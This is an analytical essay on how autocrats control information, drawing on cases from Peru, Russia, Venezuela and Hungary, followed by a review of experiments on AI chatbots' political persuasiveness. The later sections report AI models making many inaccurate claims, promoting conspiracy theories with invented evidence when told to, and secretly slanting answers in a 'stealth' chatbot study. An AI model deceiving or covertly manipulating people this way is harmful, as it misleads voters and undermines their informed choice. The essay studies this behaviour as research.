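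Fraud is the only tool in this group whose effect on votes researchers have measured with a proper experiment. For Russia's 2011 parliamentary election, five economists led by Ruben Enikolopov arranged for observers at 156 randomly chosen polling stations out of more than 3,000 in Moscow. The governing party won roughly 36% of the vote where observers were present and 47% elsewhere. That gap of about 11 points probably understates the fraud, because observers can't see everything that happens in a polling station.

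The first premise, that some regimes hold elections and control the results, is safe. But governments can do this while changing very few minds, so the second premise, that shaping beliefs contributes meaningfully to that control, needs separate evidence.

### Guriev and Treisman's informational autocrats

The economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman think that many modern autocrats stay in power mainly by shaping what the public believes. In *Informational Autocrats* (2019), they argued that rulers have increasingly relied on convincing the public of their competence, while keeping violence rare and out of sight. They also set out the argument as a formal model, which works roughly as follows.

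A ruler is either competent or incompetent, and ordinary citizens would keep him only if he were competent. They cannot observe his competence directly. Their own living standards are an unreliable sign of it, because a competent ruler may face a recession and an incompetent one may benefit from high oil prices. They also see state television, which always praises him.

A minority of citizens, including journalists, academics, senior officials and business people, can tell whether the ruler is competent, and they would tell everyone else if they were free to speak. An incompetent ruler therefore has to silence them, either by buying them off with jobs, contracts and advertising or by censoring the outlets that carry their views. Buying a person's silence costs at least as much as that person would gain from having a better ruler, so the total cost rises with the number of people who know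 the ruler is incompetent. In a country of ten million adults, paying one in twenty of them $1,000 a year would cost $500 million, and paying one in five would cost $2 billion.

That money comes out of the same budget that supports living standards. If the ruler spends too much on buying silence, citizens get poorer and start to conclude, correctly, that he is incompetent. A competent ruler faces less of this problem because he has real results to show and less to hide.

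Propaganda becomes more useful once the informed minority is quiet, because nobody respectable contradicts it. Either bribery or censorship can keep the minority quiet, so a ruler can substitute one for the other. Violence can replace propaganda, bribery and censorship, because frightened citizens don't need to be fooled. But a ruler's visible crackdown suggests he is incompetent, because a ruler whom people thought competent wouldn't need one. An incompetent ruler will therefore prefer propaganda as long as he can afford to keep the minority quiet, and turn to force when an economic shock is too large to explain away. Guriev and Treisman think the spread of education has made rule by terror less attractive to rulers, because modern economies need skilled people who think for themselves. Education also enlarges the minority that has to be bought off, and if that minority grows large enough,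 the ruler can no longer afford to deceive the rest.

Their 2022 book, *Spin Dictators*, reports a large shift among autocrats from ruling by fear to ruling by spin. Of those who came to power in the 1970s, they class 60% as ruling mainly by fear and 13% mainly by spin. For those who came to power in the 2000s, the figures are under 10% and 53%. They also find that in informational autocracies, highly educated people tend to have a lower opinion of the ruler than others do, as the model predicts.

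The shift is real, but it is weaker evidence for persuasion than it looks. Guriev and Treisman identify spin dictators by criteria such as few political killings, few political prisoners and at least some critical media. A government could meet those criteria by persuading people or by buying their support, as the PRI did. In the model, propaganda works because the ruler has also bribed or silenced the people who could refute it. A chatbot that argued for the government while newspapers remained free would lack that advantage.

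There is also a puzzle about why silence fools anybody. Viewers who know that the government censors bad news should become suspicious when they hear none. Knight and Tribin (2019), in *Opposition Media, State Censorship, and Political Accountability*, worked out how suspicious they should be:

P(bad | silence) = (p + (1 − p)cq)b / [(p + (1 − p)cq)b + p(1 − b)]

Here b is the chance, before any news arrives, that the government is bad, and p is the chance that a television station has learned nothing about whether it is. Viewers think there is a chance c that the government censors at all, and q is the share of damaging stories it stops if it censors.

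Suppose that b, p and c are all one half, and that a censoring government stops every damaging story. A viewer who hears nothing should then put the chance that the government is bad at 60%. If the government were bad and she knew that the station was free, she would see the damaging story half the time and be certain, and hear nothing the other half and stay at 50%, for an average of 75%. Censorship therefore lowers her suspicion of a bad government from an average of 75% to 60%. If she becomes sure that the government censors, silence is stronger evidence that it is bad, and her estimate rises to 67%.

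So a bad government keeps some of the benefit even when viewers know what it is doing, at the expense of good governments, whose quiet weeks now look suspicious too. Knight and Tribin show that, averaged over both kinds of government, viewers who know about the censorship are no longer misled. Real viewers don't make this calculation, but the pattern is plausible, and it suggests that a controller gains most while people don't know that anyone controls what they hear. State television seldom has that advantage for long, but a chatbot that poses as a neutral adviser might keep it for years.

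### What rulers paid for television

Bribery records from Peru allow an unusually direct comparison between media control and other kinds of control. Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran the secret police and much of the government under Fujimori, bribed almost every institution that could have checked him. He kept signed receipts and contracts and filmed the meetings. McMillan and Zoido used these records to work out what he was paying by the time of the 2000 election.

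| Who took the bribes | Usual payment per month | Estimated total per month |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of television channels | $500,000 (Channel 2) to $1.5 million (Channel 4) | Over $3 million |
| Politicians | Mostly $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 |
| Judges | Mostly $5,000 to $10,000 | About $250,000, partly a guess |

The owner of a television channel typically received about a hundred times as much as a politician. McMillan and Zoido conclude that Montesinos considered television the strongest check on the government's power.

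The size of a bribe shows only the minimum that something was worth to Montesinos. Television was worth at least millions of dollars a month to him, but judges may have been worth more than the $250,000 he paid. He needed three of the five Supreme Court judges, and he thought 17 of the 69 opposition members of Congress would be enough, so he could replace anyone who asked for too much with someone cheaper. He needed every channel with a large audience, because any one of them could expose him, so each owner could hold out for more. McMillan and Zoido give this as one reason for the difference in price. Their other reason is that television can inform the whole public about an abuse and also let people know that everyone else has heard, which makes it much easier to act together.

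Montesinos paid mainly to keep news from being reported. His contract with Channel 2 let him review each day's news before it aired, and it barred any item about a presidential or congressional candidate without his written approval. He said that no channel had aired an opposition candidate's press conference and that it "never existed". He also paid for attacks, giving one tabloid $3,000 to $4,000 for each front-page headline. The serious newspapers hardly interested him. He dismissed one with a print run of 80,000 as too small to worry about, comparing it with Channel 4, which reached two million people.

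McMillan and Zoido go further and suggest that control of the courts was useless to Montesinos without control of television, whereas television was useful even without the courts. One of their own stories makes that doubtful. In 1997 Baruch Ivcher, the main owner of Channel 2, began to broadcast investigations of Montesinos. The government stripped Ivcher, who was born abroad, of his citizenship, which made it illegal for him to own a channel, and a compliant judge handed control to minority shareholders. Ivcher later said he had refused a $19 million bribe. Without that judge, the second-largest channel in Peru might have stayed under Ivcher's control.

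### How many votes television moved

Montesinos's bribes show what he believed about television, and he could have been wrong. Russia's parliamentary election of December 1999 provides evidence of television's effect on voters. NTV was then the only national channel independent of the government, and about a quarter of the population could not receive it. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) compared the results in areas with and without the signal. Among areas with similar observed characteristics, access to the signal was close to random.

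NTV cut the vote for the government's party by 8.9 percentage points, raised the combined vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points, and reduced turnout by 3.8 points. If the 8.9-point estimate holds for the three quarters of Russians who could receive the channel, NTV lowered the party's national vote by nearly seven points, to about 23%, an effect few campaigns have matched.

The circumstances favoured a large effect. The government's party, Unity, was only a few months old, so hardly anyone had a settled loyalty to it. NTV also supported a rival bloc backed by its owner, the businessman Vladimir Gusinsky, so the 8.9 points combine the effects of uncensored news and partisan coverage. The government evidently noticed the channel's influence, and the state-controlled gas company Gazprom took it over in 2001.

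In Venezuela, researchers had data from before and after the government took a hostile television channel off the air. RCTV, the most popular station in the country, was strongly critical of Chávez. He declined to renew its twenty-year licence, which expired on 27 May 2007, and a pro-government channel took over its frequency that night. People in Caracas and Valencia could still receive a second opposition channel, Globovisión, over the air, but people elsewhere had no opposition channel unless they had cable.

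Knight and Tribin compared two national votes before RCTV's closure with three after it. Chávez's share fell by about five points in places without Globovisión and by about seven in places with it. From this difference, they estimate that continued access to an opposition channel lowered his share by two points. Audience figures help explain the effect, since viewers who lost RCTV's news but could receive Globovisión replaced about half of the lost viewing time by watching that channel.

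Two points is a modest effect, but it comes from a small difference in viewing. Households with Globovisión watched only 27 minutes more opposition news a week than they would have if their viewing had fallen as far as everyone else's. Knight and Tribin calculate that if Chávez had closed both channels, he would have gained 11 points in Caracas and Valencia relative to the rest of the country. This assumes that each of 159 lost minutes would have had the same effect as each of those 27, which is a strong assumption to make from such a small difference. The gap between places with and without Globovisión was also smaller by 2012 than in 2009. Knight and Tribin suggest that voters had learned to discount what remained on the air, as their formula would predict.

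Closing the channel also made people angry. *Collateral Censorship* (Kronick and Marshall, 2024) compared voters who lost RCTV with voters who had cable, where it soon reappeared. Those who lost it turned against Chávez by an extra three to four points over the next four elections, even though they were now watching news that was friendlier to him. They hadn't become more pessimistic about the economy or Venezuelan democracy, but seem to have been punishing him for taking away their soap operas and game shows, along with the news. In the December after the closure, he lost the constitutional referendum, the only electoral defeat of his career.

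The earlier study suggests that losing opposition television helped Chávez and the later one suggests that it hurt him, but the findings are compatible because Kronick and Marshall also find that the backlash was weaker in places without Globovisión. Friendly news won Chávez votes, but among people who had lost their favourite channel, he lost more votes over the closure than he gained from the news.

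Neither comparison measures the effect of changes across television as a whole. Kronick and Marshall used language models to classify about 4,000 hours of newscasts, and found that RCTV's main competitors became friendlier to the government after RCTV went off the air. Those channels reached nearly everyone, so any votes they changed would not show up as a difference between groups of viewers. The closure may therefore have helped Chávez overall, as Kronick and Marshall suspect, but nobody has measured by how much.

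Hungarian governments rarely needed to close news outlets, because they could pay for the coverage they wanted. *Media Capture through Favor Exchange* (Szeidl and Szucs, 2017) compares the advertising of state-owned companies, such as the national lottery, with that of private companies, which had no reason to please Orbán. In 2011, the business group of Lajos Simicska, a former roommate of Orbán's, bought a free newspaper called Metropol. Within a month, the paper's share of state companies' newspaper advertising rose from 20% to 50%. Private companies, whose customers read the same papers, barely changed their advertising. After Simicska fell out with Orbán in February 2015, state companies cut the share going to his two dailies from 60% to 20%.

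Coverage changed along with the flow of advertising money. After the quarrel, Simicska's main paper, Magyar Nemzet, published many more stories about government corruption. When a business group with links to an Orbán ally bought the news site Origo in 2016, its corruption coverage fell relative to that of a similar site. Owners might have slanted the news out of conviction and received the advertising as a bonus, so Szeidl and Szucs (2021) use a model to separate conviction from favours, and find that both mattered.

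The arrangement outlasted Simicska. MJRC's *New Report Reveals Political Influence Skewing Financial Outcomes in Hungarian Media* (2025) summarises a study of 20 media companies in which outlets close to Fidesz received an outsized share of state advertising, often regardless of audience size. The party also bought advertising itself, and according to Transitions' *Diminishing Returns on Media Capture*, its online reach shrank after Meta stopped carrying political advertising in the EU in October 2025.

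None of this research measures the effect of media control on votes. Szeidl and Szucs show that public money bought less critical newspaper coverage, but they don't measure its effect on what voters believed. We can calculate how many more seats Fidesz won in 2014 than its 45% of the vote would have given it proportionally, but we can only guess how much of that 45% it owed to friendly media.

### Persuasion without the other tools

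The largest effect on votes that these studies measured directly was NTV's, at about nine points. An effect that size would decide many elections. In the worked example of a hollow election, where the invented difference between a good record and a bad one was eight points, it would be just enough to cancel out a government's performance. But NTV's effect came from an election with a brand-new governing party, and the effects in Venezuela were smaller and partly cancelled by anger at the closure. The second premise therefore holds in a limited form. Controlling information has contributed meaningfully to rulers' control, shifting votes by between a couple of points and nine where researchers could measure it, and rulers have valued it enough to pay a great deal for it.

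Control of the media nearly always depended on something other than persuasion. Montesinos needed cash and a judge, Chávez needed the power to refuse a licence, and Orbán needed the advertising budgets of state companies. These cases can't show that a party with a very persuasive AI system would fail, because it wouldn't have to take over a television station. They also can't show that it would succeed, because they mostly measure what happens when voters lose or keep access to critical media, whereas an AI persuader would add messages without removing critics.

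Chávez also sometimes broadcast his own messages, with less impressive results. His government could interrupt every broadcast channel without warning for an official message, known as a cadena. Knight and Tribin (2016), in *The Limits of Propaganda*, tracked audiences during cadenas and found that the people who stopped watching were mostly viewers of opposition news, so the messages lost many of the people Chávez most needed to persuade. People would be less likely to leave a private conversation with an AI that they had chosen to start, although a committed opponent might never start one.

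No electoral autocracy described here has relied on persuasion alone. Singapore, Schedler's example of restraint, may come closest, since its government uses little violence and incomes have risen for decades under its rule. But its leaders have sued opposition politicians for defamation and kept newspapers under a licensing law, and the electoral system gave the ruling party 87 of 97 elected seats in 2025 for about 66% of the vote. The party might well win without any of that, simply because people are satisfied with its record.

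The closest thing to a test of persuasion alone comes from a democracy, Italy under Silvio Berlusconi. His family company owned the country's three main private television channels, and while he was prime minister from 2001 to 2006, his government also had a lot of influence over the public broadcaster. Italian courts stayed independent enough to keep prosecuting him, the opposition organised freely, and officials counted the votes honestly. Television may be why the 2006 election was so close, but he still lost by about 25,000 votes out of 38 million.

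## How far AI conversations move political views

Unlike Berlusconi's channels, which sent everyone the same broadcast, a chatbot can answer a person who disagrees. Researchers have run large experiments to see how far chatbots can change people's political views. In most of them, paid participants rate a political statement or a candidate from 0 to 100, exchange messages with an AI model instructed to change their mind, and then give a second rating. Researchers compare them with people who chatted about something unrelated, or who talked to a model arguing for the other side.

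The results are in points on that scale, which don't translate directly into votes. Someone whose support for a candidate rises from 20 to 30 will still vote for the opponent, while someone who moves only from 47 to 53 may well switch. The number of votes a ten-point effect changes therefore depends on how many people started near the middle.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, is the largest of these studies. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 models, for nine minutes on average. The typical version of the AI moved opinion by 9.4 points. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o changed people's views 41% more than reading a 200-word message from the same model.

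The main purpose was to find out which features of a model make it persuasive.

| Change to the AI | Gain in persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in its original training | 1.6 points |
| Replacing GPT-4o's August 2024 version with that of March 2025 | 3.5 points |
| Having a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 replies (freely available models) | 2.3 points |
| Telling it to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
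| Giving it information about the listener | 0.4 points |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size, but OpenAI gave them different further training after the initial training on text. That further training made more difference to persuasiveness than a hundredfold increase in computing power would, by the study's estimates. The method of picking replies used a model trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind the most. This method raised the persuasive effect of a small version of Meta's Llama from about six points to nine, level with the older GPT-4o.

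Personal information did little to make the models more persuasive, although fears about AI in politics often centre on a system that knows each voter's weaknesses. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models people's starting opinions and the reasons for them, and in some versions also their age, party and other details. No method of using this information added as much as a point. Earlier experiments led by the political scientist Lisa Argyle found no benefit from tailoring, according to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026). Her team found no benefit from conversation either, which conflicts with Hackenburg's newer and much larger study.

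The researchers tried eight instructions, and telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Other instructions included telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, a method in which campaigners ask people about their own experiences. Deep canvassing and moral appeals did worse than the plain instruction to persuade. Each extra factual claim in a conversation was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion.

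Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a developer who combined the most effective features could build an AI that moved opinion by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of the AI's factual claims would be inaccurate.

### Candidates are harder to move than issues

Elections are mostly about candidates and parties, and many voters made up their minds about those long ago. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run before three national elections. In late August and early September 2024, 2,306 Americans talked to a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Likely Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris model moved 3.9 points towards her, about four times the effect of video advertisements in earlier campaigns, according to 404 Media's *Scientists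 Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*. Harris voters who talked to the pro-Trump model moved less towards him, by 1.5 points according to 404 Media and a little over two according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*.

The effects were larger elsewhere. The team repeated the experiment with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections, and the models shifted candidate ratings by around 10 points. An experiment with about 500 people in Massachusetts, where voters were about to decide whether to legalise psychedelic drugs, moved opinion by 10 to 14 points.

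David Rand, a senior author of both 2025 papers, thinks prior exposure explains much of the difference. He told 404 Media that people who have already heard more arguments and evidence respond less to new evidence. Harris and Trump were familiar figures in a long, heavily covered campaign, so Americans had already heard most of what a chatbot could tell them. Canadian campaigns start only shortly before the vote.

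The evidence from television fits this explanation, since NTV had its nine-point effect on a Russian party that was only a few months old. If Rand is right, AI persuasion would be most effective in referendums, local races and contests between newcomers, and least effective for or against a leader whom voters have watched for years. That is mildly reassuring about hollow elections, because keeping a bad government in power means persuading people who have lived under it. A controller might still have some influence by changing voters' views on particular policies without mentioning the leader. Experiments on single issues cannot show whether those voters would then change parties.

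### AI against champion debaters

Until recently, it was unclear whether AI was more persuasive than humans. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a review of seven studies from 2023 to 2025 in which the two were about equal on average. The newest models are more persuasive than humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with five classes of human persuader in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. The people being persuaded weren't told whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

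The first three experiments covered ten British policy questions. The AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were told to supply information because that had worked best in the earlier study. The human experts competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
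| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 | About three hours of practice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | Saw the questions a week ahead | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | Chose the questions and had eight hours of paid research | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | Two further sessions of four hours | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

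The researchers coached the debaters with a tool that let them practise against the AI and reread their old conversations. For each conversation, the tool showed how far they had shifted the other person's views and what the AI would have written in their place at any point. After coaching, the debaters made about 50% more factual claims, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. The last two rows of the table come from slightly different comparisons. When the researchers compared the debaters only with the AI in the same experiment, the AI's lead was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after.

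Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of each of the 275 people in the first two experiments, since averages can hide a few exceptional persuaders. The best, a coached debater, was four points less persuasive than the AI. Of the people who began by opposing the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with between 24% and 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the type of human persuader.

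### Why the AI wins

Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. To test whether speed and length explained the AI's lead, the researchers made some of the models wait about 92 seconds before each reply and keep to roughly the debaters' length. With these limits, the best estimate of the AI's lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points.

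The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. People's ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell by about half as much. Across all the groups of humans and AI models in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Once the researchers allowed for the number of claims, they could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

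So the AI's advantage seems to come from producing more material, and probably not from any special insight into people. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the AI's handicap changed speed and length together. Long, instant replies may also leave people less time to think of objections. The humans were handicapped too, because unlike campaign volunteers, they could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for an answer.

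It is also unclear why the number of claims matters. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim may persuade a little, that a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument a person cares about, or that people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. Which explanation is right matters for democracy, because voters who respond to the arguments are at least using reasons, while voters impressed by the list's length would not be. On Klenk's definition, an AI designed to impress voters this way would be manipulating them.

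A model that only draws with a world champion at human speed is still a concern, because it can hold a million conversations at once rather than one.

### From opinions to money

The fourth experiment used real money because people can change a rating on a scale without giving anything up. Each of the 2,888 participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 canvassers, or to an AI about an unrelated topic, then chose how much, if any, of a £1 bonus to donate to Save the Children. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity.

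The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. Part of the AI's advantage came from getting more people to give, but donors also gave more after talking to it. This is good evidence that AI persuasion can affect what people do as well as how they answer surveys. But donating here was very different from voting, because hardly anyone opposes Save the Children, and giving away a pound one has just received doesn't require breaking with a party or with the family and friends who support it.

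### Does the AI have to tell the truth?

A bad government could use AI to persuade people. Whether honesty would restrain that AI depends on how well AI can persuade with false claims and on whether instructing it to be truthful makes much difference.

In the 2025 study, 81% of the models' claims were accurate overall, but the most persuasive settings tended to produce more errors. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to supply information, its share of accurate claims dropped from 78% to 62%. The errors don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, because when Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it became no more convincing. Rand's explanation is that a model pushed to supply more and more facts runs out of accurate ones and starts inventing others.

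In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, the models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, in a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), point out that this can happen even when the models have explicit instructions to stay truthful.

People are poor at noticing such errors. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people thought the persuader had lied.

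Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested truth against falsehood most directly, in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as a government plot to spread chemicals from aircraft. About nine in ten of the theories were rated false in fact-checking. Each person talked to a model that argued either for or against the theory they had named. The first three experiments used GPT-4o and changed only its restrictions.

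| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | Belief rose 13.6 points | Belief fell 12.1 points |
| Standard version | Rose 11.9 | Fell 12.9 |
| Standard version, told to use only accurate arguments | Rose 4.6 | Fell 11.0 |

When the AI was not instructed to be accurate, it could promote a false theory about as well as it could refute one, although refutation produced more of the very large changes of mind. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards at the time made no noticeable difference. Instructing the AI to be accurate reduced its ability to promote false theories by roughly two thirds and barely affected its ability to refute them.

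The instruction stopped the AI from promoting the theory in about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to, and the AI often argued against the theory once it had begun to set out accurate facts. In the other conversations, it still tried to persuade but was less successful. It could still mislead by choosing true facts and leaving out their context, a practice known as paltering.

These results give some support to the idea that honesty restrains a persuader. But the theories in the experiment were mostly false, so few facts supported them. Even a bad government has some real achievements that its AI could cite, so the same instruction might restrain that AI less.

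In a fourth experiment, with 1,272 people, Costello and colleagues allowed four newer models to invent evidence, and the effect on belief varied widely by developer. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the conspiracy theories by 23 points, Grok 4 by 21 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories it was told to promote, and belief fell by 14 points. The results differed mainly because GPT-5.2 seldom followed the instruction to promote the theories, whereas the other three models nearly always did. Differences in capability explained little of the gap.

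The damage was also reversible. In the first experiment, the researchers told people that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19 points, to below its starting level. This suggests that a rival persuader could undo a good deal of manipulation if it reached the same voters. The test was optimistic, though, because the correction came immediately and the researchers admitted the deception.

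In the fourth experiment, people who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory were at most slightly more willing to post in its favour, even when their belief in it had risen a lot. That reluctance would limit how far falsehoods spread from person to person. It offers less protection in an election, because ballots are secret and a change in private belief is enough to change a vote. Journalists and rival parties might also be slower to notice a shift in opinion that people weren't posting about.

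### Persuasion by telephone

All of these conversations took place in text, which suits an AI that can write 300 words instantly. Speech removes much of that advantage, because at an ordinary pace of about 150 words a minute, the AI's typical 300-word reply would take two minutes to say aloud.

A study in the journal *PNAS*, led by Ethan Busby of Brigham Young University, tested AI persuasion over the telephone, mainly to learn whether listeners find male voices more persuasive. Dolan (2026) reports in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive* that the team recruited about 4,300 American adults through a survey company in May and June 2025. Participants first answered questions about public spending on defence and on aid to the poor. The researchers then assigned each person one of the two subjects and a caller with a male- or female-sounding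 voice.

According to the Russian newspaper Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), the calls lasted two or three minutes and used GPT-4o with 14 synthetic voices. The AI asked for each person's opinion and then argued for the opposite one. Participants knew in advance that they would be talking to an AI, but the AI didn't repeat this during the call. On average, participants' views moved towards the AI's side.

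The sex of the voice made no overall difference. People changed their views more on defence than on aid to the poor, and women changed theirs somewhat more than men did. The team's summary, *The Sound of Persuasion*, reports that female-sounding voices were less persuasive when they took positions that clashed with stereotypes about women, but this result came from an exploratory analysis of smaller groups.

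The study shows that AI persuasion doesn't depend on long written replies, and a brief call is closer to ordinary campaigning than a 14-minute text exchange. But every caller was an AI, so the experiment can't show whether a model would do better than a human volunteer. If AI is more persuasive than people in text because it makes more claims, its lead should be smaller in speech.

### How long the effects last

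Much of the effect fades within weeks. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* found that about a third of the effect on voters remained more than a month later.

The longest follow-up comes from the contest with the debaters and canvassers. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 people from their first three experiments rate the same policies again, five to ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. In the donation experiment, people received another pound after four and a half months and decided again how much to give, and there was no detectable effect.

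The effect on people's opinions seems to fade quickly at first and more slowly afterwards. At the first month's rate, only about 1% of it would have been left after five months, but the follow-up found about 15%. This comparison is rough, because the studies used different models and issues. Still, an effect that lasts for months is hard to explain as people telling researchers what they wanted to hear.

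A shift of two points on a 100-point scale wouldn't do much to protect a bad government. Whoever controlled the AI would need to reach voters shortly before the election or keep talking to them throughout the term. The effects of repeated conversations might add up, or people might grow tired of them and learn to discount what they heard, as Knight and Tribin think Venezuelan television viewers did.

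### Recruited listeners and assigned topics

Participants in all these experiments had agreed to take part, and researchers generally paid them. Those in the 2026 text experiments earned about £12 an hour, and a typical policy conversation lasted 14 minutes. Few voters would spend that long discussing a tax proposal with a stranger who disagreed with them. The people a campaign most needs to reach may be the least likely to sign up for such a study, and might respond differently if they did.

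Participants also heard only one side, whereas during a campaign other sources might provide the kind of correction that Costello and colleagues did. Apart from the donation test, the main results are ratings on a scale. Even the experiments on candidates mostly measured the preferences people reported to researchers, not whether or how they voted.

The experiments could understate how persuasive AI is. They mostly tested single conversations with an unfamiliar AI, whereas people may come to trust an assistant they use every day. The newest models tested date from the first half of 2026, and developers have released stronger ones since.

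Assigning participants a topic may matter more than any of this. In ordinary use, people choose what to ask a chatbot, and most of their questions have nothing to do with elections. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found that a chatbot that argued its case only when the subject came up naturally had about a tenth of the effect of a single openly persuasive conversation.

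## From experiments to an electorate

Anyone who wanted to influence voters through an everyday AI assistant would have to wait for the right subject to come up. Kalla, a political scientist at Yale, ran an eight-week experiment to test how much someone who waited this way could achieve. He registered his plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick the most striking analysis afterwards.

### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

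Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. People in the stealth group used a custom-built chatbot that, without telling them, argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally. A comparison group used an unmodified chatbot. The third group used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to change their minds.

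| Group | Shift in attitude | Shift on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth persuasion for eight weeks | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

A standard deviation measures how spread out people's answers are. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.034 standard deviations moves someone from the middle past about 1% of other people, and a shift of 0.36 moves them past about 14%.

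Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracies, because they assign people to openly persuasive conversations, which commercial chatbots can't force on anyone. His design supports this conclusion well. The openly persuasive conversation changed participants' views a lot, so they weren't unusually stubborn. The same experiment tested both kinds of persuasion, so differences between studies can't explain the gap between their effects.

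The size of the gap is less certain. The open conversation came after the period of ordinary chatbot use, so its effect had little time to fade if Kalla measured attitudes soon afterwards. If it faded as quickly as the effects in earlier experiments, about a third would remain after a month, or 0.12 standard deviations, which is still more than three times the stealth effect rather than ten times.

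The stealth estimate is also imprecise. With three equal groups of about 1,050 people, a simple comparison of two of them would have a margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's starting views would narrow that margin, but the true effect could still be zero or twice the estimate. Even the top of the unadjusted range is about a third of the effect of one open conversation.

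The effect may have been small because the policy rarely came up or because the chatbot's arguments were weak. The 0.034 is an average over everyone in the stealth group, including anyone who never mentioned the policy. If it came up with only one person in ten, the chatbot would have moved those people by about 0.34 standard deviations, nearly as much as an open argument. A controller could then have more influence by slanting answers on many subjects, such as prices, schools and hospitals. If the policy came up with nearly everyone, the arguments were weak, and covering more subjects would help less.

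Kalla's chatbot argued against whatever each person already thought. A party's chatbot would push everyone in the same direction, so it could also firm up wavering supporters, and it could work for a whole term of office rather than eight weeks. But it would have to change votes, and someone who changes her mind about one economic policy usually stays with the same party.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) agrees with Kalla on quieter influence. It found that a model told to argue for a side moved people towards it, while a model left to answer in its usual way had no detectable effect. The second result was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. So the mild political slant that a model picks up by accident in training may do less harm than critics fear, at least over a single conversation.

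### Chatbots and AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns can bring up politics themselves, and before the American midterms of November 2026, some used chatbots to start conversations with voters by text message. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes systems loaded with campaign-approved material. They can hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about and, in some cases, try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in heavily Republican West Virginia, used them. He called himself "personally pretty against AI" but wanted more voters to feel that his campaign was listening.

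NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that companies train such bots to sound like the candidate and use what voters tell them to shape later messages. Some people in the text-messaging industry expect the bots to revolutionize campaigning, while others think political texts are a limited and annoying tool that AI won't improve.

The published response rates support the doubters. According to Tadepalli, citing the CBS reporting, one campaign found that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot, and that 10 to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. For every 100,000 voters targeted, that means 1,700 who replied and 170 to 340 who stayed for at least an hour. If 5% of those 1,700 had changed their vote, the campaign would have gained 85 votes, before any of the effect wore off.

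Other evidence suggests that the problem goes beyond text messages. *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a summary by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 of a news feature from *Science*, reports that 73 of 8,000 people (under 1%) were willing to talk about politics with an AI. In AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), David Rand, who helped run several of the large laboratory studies, also calls getting people to engage a high bar, though he expects chatbots to become a bigger part of campaigning.

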